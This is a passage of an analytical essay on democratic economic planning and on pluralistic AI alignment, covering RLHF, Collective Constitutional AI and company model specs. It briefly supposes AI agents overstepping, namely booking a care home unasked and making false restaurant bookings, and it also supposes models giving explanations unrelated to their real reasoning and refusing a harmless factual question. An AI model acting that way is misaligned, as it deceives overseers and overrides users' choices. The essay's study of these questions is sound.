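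The Data Matrix would make no decisions, unlike the all-knowing AI planner that Sandbu imagined. It might warn a firm that a supplier was overloaded and suggest another, but the firm could ignore the advice. Advice can still steer people. The HUD tool could not repeal a regulation either, but its form made agreeing much easier than disagreeing. Benanav would let firms follow the automatic advice as much as they liked, and a board with hundreds of proposals to read might rely on the forecasts in the same way. Open data would at least let outsiders produce rival forecasts.

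Anonymous records may not protect everyone. If only one person in a village buys a certain medicine, the neighbours may be able to work out who it is.

### Morozov's objections

Morozov mainly objects that values would reach people from distant committees. In an earlier essay, he imagined a board that requires AI systems to be fair, respect privacy, save energy and promote well-being. The resulting systems might meet every standard and still feel "designed over our heads". As he reads Benanav, new values come mainly from voluntary groups and then pass through boards and firms to the public, losing meaning at each stage.

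Benanav answers that the boards would choose between projects rather than hand down a list of values. People would discover what they value by trying things and living with the results, as they do when they have a child or move to another country. He adds that large AI systems need computers, energy and skilled staff, so someone has to decide what to give up for them.

Morozov replies that this misses the point, because he was writing about alienation and never said that boards would stifle innovation. He is right that people can feel that others have decided for them even after a fair vote. But a city's AI system would still need funding in his version of socialism. He concedes that he has offered a "mood board" instead of blueprints, so nobody can tell whether people would feel any less alienated from such decisions.

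His other main objection is that firms would still have to put efficiency first. They would have fixed budgets and could lose their independence if they kept failing, so they would have to justify everything they did financially before anything else. A care home, for example, would simply be trying to provide care efficiently.

The essays contain a partial answer. Benanav wants to keep efficiency as one value among several but remove the reward for maximising it. Organisations would have to stay within a budget rather than pursue profit. For example, a care home with 1,000 staff hours a week could not exceed them, but if it found a quicker way to do the laundry, it could spend the time saved talking to residents.

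Morozov's case is stronger for firms that sell to consumers. If a bakery gives its staff shorter shifts and charges more for bread, shoppers may take their custom, and the bakery's points, to a cheaper rival. Benanav limits this pressure, because the rival can't expand without a board's approval, and workers keep their pay if their firm closes through no fault of theirs. But limits on expansion would protect bad bakeries as well as those that treat their staff well.

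Morozov also doubts that anyone would fight for a system that seems to consist of meetings about scarce resources, and complains that Benanav doesn't explain how such a system could come about. Benanav says worker-run firms need meetings only for irreversible decisions, serious risks and coordination between teams. Autonomy's *Beyond capitalism*, a follow-up in the same series, is about putting the design into practice.

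Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German idealism and media theory, also joined the debate and, by Morozov's account, imagined algorithms replacing chief executives. Morozov calls this science fiction. He argues that the heads of AI companies raise billions by telling persuasive stories, and that management is the least important part of their work. Weatherby's idea would also fit poorly with Benanav's wish for workers to run their firms.

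### Who would control investment?

Hayek warned that a single plan concentrates power even if voters choose the planners. Benanav's boards would spend only about a fifth of society's resources, but they could also create, change or close any firm, and even a self-employed person counts as a firm. A hairdresser who wanted her own salon couldn't save up for it and would have to persuade a board, because credits can't buy business equipment.

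Benanav points out that a small number of investors, executives and officials already control investment, and the public elects few of them. Under his proposal, voters could remove members of the boards, panels of citizens chosen by lot would report on them, and firms could take complaints of unfair treatment to independent courts. Everyone would also get an equal budget of "free points" to give to political parties and other voluntary associations, so the rich couldn't outspend the poor. A basic income and free public services would make it safer to criticise a board, a protection Soviet managers didn't have.

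Benanav leaves open how people would elect the boards, and the boards' division of power depends on that choice. If each sector holds its own election, different groups will probably control different boards, though workers might protect their own industry even when this harms everyone else. He also considers a single national vote that would decide the make-up of every board. A party with 51 per cent of that vote could control all twenty boards and, through them, nearly all new investment. His third option, which is probably the safest, gives each board two chambers, one elected by the sector and one by the whole country.

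The courts would limit the boards less than it might seem, because a judge could find that a board had broken its own procedures, but not that it should have preferred nurseries to an AI application. Benanav treats that as a political choice. Hayek wanted fixed rules to prevent this kind of discretion. An inventor whom the board turned down could apply again or find a firm willing to test the idea within its ordinary budget, but there would be no second board for the same industry.

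Newspapers are the most worrying case. Voluntary associations could spend their free points on premises and equipment, but Benanav doesn't allow them to hire anyone. A newspaper with paid reporters would therefore have to be a firm, and the board that could close it might be the one its reporters were investigating. He could solve this by letting associations pay their staff, but then he would have to give up his principle that all work in them is voluntary.

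## AI models trained on more than one set of values

Benanav's boards would vote on each large project, but a chatbot gives too many answers for anyone to vote on each one. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than a billion people use AI systems each month. Users disagree about religion, politics and family life, and a developer has to decide in advance how one model will answer them all.

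### How an average erases a minority

The standard way to train a chatbot on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores any possible answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. These scores rank all answers in a single order, which is the same for every user.

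Suppose people ask a chatbot what to do about a widowed father who can no longer live alone. Answer A recommends a good care home, and answer B recommends that he move in with his children. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B. A reward model trained on these ratings gives A the higher score, and a chatbot that simply maximises the score recommends the care home every time, so the answer that 30 raters preferred never appears.

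Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which can soften the effect. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives A and B in the ratio

(70/30)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the model recommends the care home 70 per cent of the time, the same as the raters. If β is 0.1, it does so about 4,800 times for every time it recommends the family home. Whether the minority view survives can therefore depend on a technical setting that few users have heard of.

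In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues object that this method fits models to an "average" preference and treats disagreement as noise. They also report early evidence, from their own and others' experiments, that standard training narrows the range of opinions a model expresses.

### Three kinds of pluralism

The roadmap defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

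| Kind | What the model does | Advice about the father |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers | Explains the case for each home |
| Steerable | Answers from a viewpoint that someone specifies | Recommends the family home if the user wants advice from a tradition that favours it |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Recommends the care home in 70 per cent of conversations |

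Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The second test is risky because many people can believe something false. Sorensen and colleagues let developers add further limits, such as safety rules. They also suggest that a model could show how much support each answer has, though models of the time did this badly.

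Steering requires someone to decide which viewpoints to allow. It can also lead to stereotyping, for example if a model learns where a user's parents were born and assumes the family would reject a care home.

Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting how people will answer a survey, but it is a poor way to give advice. Each user still gets one opinion, chosen at random, and a harmful opinion that 5 per cent of people hold turns up 5 per cent of the time. The developer also has to choose which population the model should match, and a view that 30 per cent of Americans hold might be the majority view in another country.

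Researchers have since developed methods for all three. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes reward models that learn the preferences of one user or group. It also describes surveys that test whether a model's answers match a population's. For Overton pluralism, an earlier system combined a general model with several models of particular communities, and used another model to summarise their responses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes a way to train one small model to give several perspectives by itself.

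### Collective Constitutional AI

These methods still leave a developer to choose the values. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tried asking the public. It partnered with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into technology. They used Anthropic's constitutional AI method, in which a model compares pairs of answers against written principles. The model's choices replace human ratings of how harmful the answers are. CIP expected the public to find written principles easier to understand and oversee than earlier training methods.

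Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned public opinion into training principles:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region. The team excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave. The team wrote the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant.
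3. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the team multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other.
4. The team took the statements with the highest scores until it had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score to get in was 0.723.
5. Researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
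6. The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

Multiplying the shares favours statements that both groups like. One group was nearly twice as large as the other, so suppose it contained 65 per cent of the participants.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
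| X | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

X has more supporters, but only Y becomes a principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is partly fair because two groups can't represent every minority. If one in twenty members of the larger group belongs to a small religious community, that whole community could reject a statement and 95 per cent of the group could still agree with it. The rule also gives a minority some protection against principles it dislikes, but no way to add one that the majority opposes.

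The researchers also had to decide how much weight to give each principle, although the constitution doesn't list any weights. Anthropic's version uses the word "harmless" six times, and repeating an idea gives it more influence in training. The public version included each idea once, whether it had barely passed or had almost everyone's support. The team considered giving popular principles more weight but kept the format close to Anthropic's so that it could compare the models.

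### What the public's principles changed

The public's constitution and Anthropic's had about half their ideas in common. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and the needs of disabled people. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often described what to avoid.

These differences seem to have affected the models. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the standard model refused to answer. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the gap was comparatively large for disability. The models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The standard model had a small lead on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.

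On political questions, neither model favoured liberals or conservatives more than the other did. But the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the other model's, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for impartiality, and this made the model slightly worse at distributional pluralism, which suggests that people may want a chatbot to behave differently from how they do.

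The experiment showed that a thousand people could produce workable principles, and that training a model on them did not make it noticeably less capable. It did not establish how closely the model followed them. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposed combining the public's wishes with expert knowledge.

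Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they left tradeoffs between principles to the model. Participants might want answers that are both honest and kind, but they never said what the model should do when the truth is unkind. Boston's officials had similarly asked residents for goals and then decided themselves how much each goal should count. Nobody deliberately made that decision for the model. Its training determined how it balanced the principles, in ways that its makers could not fully describe.

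### Does pluralism only postpone the choice?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that unresolved tradeoffs are a problem for every such method. A developer can keep a Pareto frontier of possible behaviours, but a model has to pick one when it acts. A system that moderates an online forum, for example, must delete a post or leave it up, even if free expression and safety both matter. Spizzirri sees three ways to pick: a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break, or a human decision each time, which is impractical for a system with millions of users. Written principles don't avoid the problem, because telling a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when the two conflict.

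Postponing a choice can still be worthwhile if it moves the decision to someone better placed to make it. A chatbot that explains both options for the father leaves the decision to his family, who know him and will live with the result, whereas an AI agent that books the care home without asking has made the decision for them. Spizzirri's objection therefore matters more as people use AI to carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

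He is less convincing when he treats any choice made without a common scale as either arbitrary or based on hidden weights. The council in the earlier example could vote for project C, for reasons its members could explain, without anyone deciding how many homes a park is worth. A model could follow a similar procedure, though somebody would have to choose it.

Spizzirri objects to fixing written values permanently, not to writing them down, because their meaning changes as AI changes. A developer might once have taken "transparency" to mean that a model explains its reasoning clearly. But a capable model can meet that definition with a clear explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. He thinks fixed rules are often good enough for limited tools that people monitor, but he wants the values of systems that act independently to stay open to revision. He admits that nobody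 knows whether this can work. It would also give a lot of power to whoever makes the revisions. The transplant network, for example, changed a weight that affected lung patients before asking for comments.

### A floor of honesty, accuracy and lawfulness

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) worry that pluralists respect too many values. People say they want accurate answers, but they reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. In a place where bribery is normal, a model that adapted to local preferences would help its users pay bribes.

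The proposed solution is structured like a constrained optimisation. The objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. The constraints are accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and a model should refuse a request if it can't satisfy all three. Pluralism is welcome within those limits, both in language and manners and in real tradeoffs between values. Advice about the father's care would fall within those limits.

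Suppose a patient would take a medicine more reliably after hearing an exaggerated account of its benefits. A model that weighed honesty against health might exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan's rule makes honesty a constraint, so a model following it could emphasise the real benefits but could not make any claim it represented as false.

Sorensen and colleagues allow restrictions on what counts as a reasonable answer, so the two sides disagree mainly about how central those restrictions should be. Accuracy is the easiest restriction to defend. It would stop a model from presenting the claim that the moon landing was faked as one reasonable view among several, however many people believed it.

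Lawfulness raises the hardest problem, because a model that did whatever the authorities in Xinjiang called lawful would have helped them find people to detain. Kazeev and Phan can reply that they use "the rule of law" to mean predictable rules that also bind the state, and that the rules in Xinjiang did not bind it. But then someone has to judge whether each government obeys its own laws, and that may be a company that wants to do business in the country. Kazeev and Phan accept that where a law requires models to endorse a false claim, a developer must either obey or leave the market.

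### Who chose the categories?

A model can offer many answers while its developers keep control of the terms in which it describes the world. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls this problem "ontological flattening". It happens when developers turn an idea that people understand in different ways into one technical category, then treat that category as neutral and hard to challenge.

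One of his cases is a project that trained an image generator to produce images of more inclusive public spaces. Over two years, the project worked with 30 community organisations to produce 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the project used majority votes to decide which image the model should learn from.

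In tests, people preferred the new model's images to the original's more often than the reverse, though they often preferred neither. A neutral vote might mean that the images were equally good, that one looked safer and the other more welcoming, or that nobody can judge safety from a picture. The training method could learn only from votes that picked a winner, so it could not use these distinctions. One person may also feel safe on a busy street and another on a quiet one, but the model learns a single meaning of "safety" from both their votes.

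Mushkani accepts that any usable model has to simplify. He considers this legitimate if the model's scope is limited, its makers record their reasons and any dissent, and the people affected can get the categories changed. The project's participants also helped choose the six criteria, which is better than leaving the choice to engineers. Mushkani draws his evidence from his own related projects and describes his checklist for auditing AI systems as unvalidated.

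His objection applies well to Collective Constitutional AI. Moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because chatbots at the time could not do so. The technical reason was sensible, but the removal also kept a serious political question out of the vote. An AI agent with access to email could now report its user to the police, and the public constitution contains no guidance on whether it should. The team published its data and code, so outsiders can criticise such decisions, but participants could not appeal against them.

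Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, goes further and doubts that values are suitable to optimise at all. She argues that values get their meaning from social life, just as a wink and a twitch mean different things although the movement is the same. Anthropologists learn such meanings by living in a community for one to three years, which she admits is impractical for AI developers. Her argument is a good reason to distrust a quick survey of values, but it helps less when a developer still has to release a model.

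### Many institutions or one optimiser

If no single list of values is neutral, one response is to let many bodies write their own. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call for "many legitimate centers of oversight" instead of a single institution. Communities could adapt models to their own values, and independent bodies could audit the models and settle disputes.

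The group wants AI to help people live well, not only to avoid harm, and recognises that this could become paternalism. It distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". A user who asks a model to discourage late-night gambling has consented to the interference. If the company decides that everyone should gamble less and quietly steers them, it has imposed its own goal.

Spreading the decisions across many bodies means that a mistake by one affects fewer people, others can learn from it, and users can leave. But many of these bodies might adapt the same few underlying models and so share their blind spots. Communities can also suppress dissenters. A teenager in a strict religious community gains little if its leaders, instead of a technology company, control what the model will discuss. Laukkonen and colleagues want both individuals and communities to decide, but the two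 will sometimes disagree, and individuals would then need the right to use a different model.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that a single optimiser would run into trouble even with excellent values. They imagine rival AI assistants that make false restaurant bookings to keep tables available for their users. The restaurants respond by overbooking. Every system does well by its own objective, but people end up unable to dine at restaurants that are officially full and have empty tables.

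The mathematics of ordinary training assumes that the probability of reaching situation s′ after taking action a in situation s is a fixed number, P(s′ | s, a). Once a system is in use, other people and machines react to its behavior, so the probability depends on its policy π and becomes P_π(s′ | s, a). The more the system exploits old patterns in their behavior, the more reason they have to change it. Robson and Tosi made a similar point about economic planners.

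Trivedi and colleagues also argue that an arrangement can coordinate people only while they accept it. If people come to see it as illegitimate, perhaps because they had no say in it, they resist it, work around it or withdraw. Parents in Boston resisted a timetable that met most of the officials' chosen goals better than the old one did, and Soviet managers worked around their targets.

Xinjiang is a counterexample. Its residents had strong reasons to reject the police platform, but it kept operating because they could neither resist nor leave. A lack of legitimacy will stop an optimiser only if people have some power to withhold cooperation. The argument is therefore a good reason for a developer in an open society to consult the public, but the need for legitimacy does little to restrain a government that can use force.

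### What the companies' own rules say

For now, companies write the rules for the most widely used models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revised spec lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

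According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning, much as Hayek might have warned about planners, that a model undermines this agency if it privately decides what a person "really" wants or "what future society should choose".

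The Spec combines the Overton and steerable approaches to plural values. A user who has called herself a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it predicts they would like it. When the model helps someone compare job offers, it may use a preference they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it says so and lets them correct it.

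The rules also address the abuse of power. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes red lines against using its models for crimes against humanity or mass surveillance, and thezvi reports that they did not change in October. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it does not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few".

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's current guidance for Claude. As thezvi notes, it relies more on character and virtue, whereas OpenAI relies more on rules. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes the constitution's instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The instruction applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

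If Claude followed that rule reliably, it could hold back a would-be dictator much as reluctant soldiers and officials can. But Anthropic could train a version of Claude without the rule, while an army can't change a soldier's conscience at will. Claude would also have to judge which uses of power are illegitimate, which is often what is in dispute.

Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The five values also often conflict, as thezvi points out. Many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they would not help a model with a hard case.

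Publishing the rules lets outsiders see what has changed. thezvi compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI had lowered the rank of a rule on controlling side effects, so users can now override it. Infobae reports that OpenAI has invited comments on its values and the tradeoffs between them, but the company still makes the final decision. Users who disagree can switch to Claude, but a company, Anthropic, wrote its rules too.
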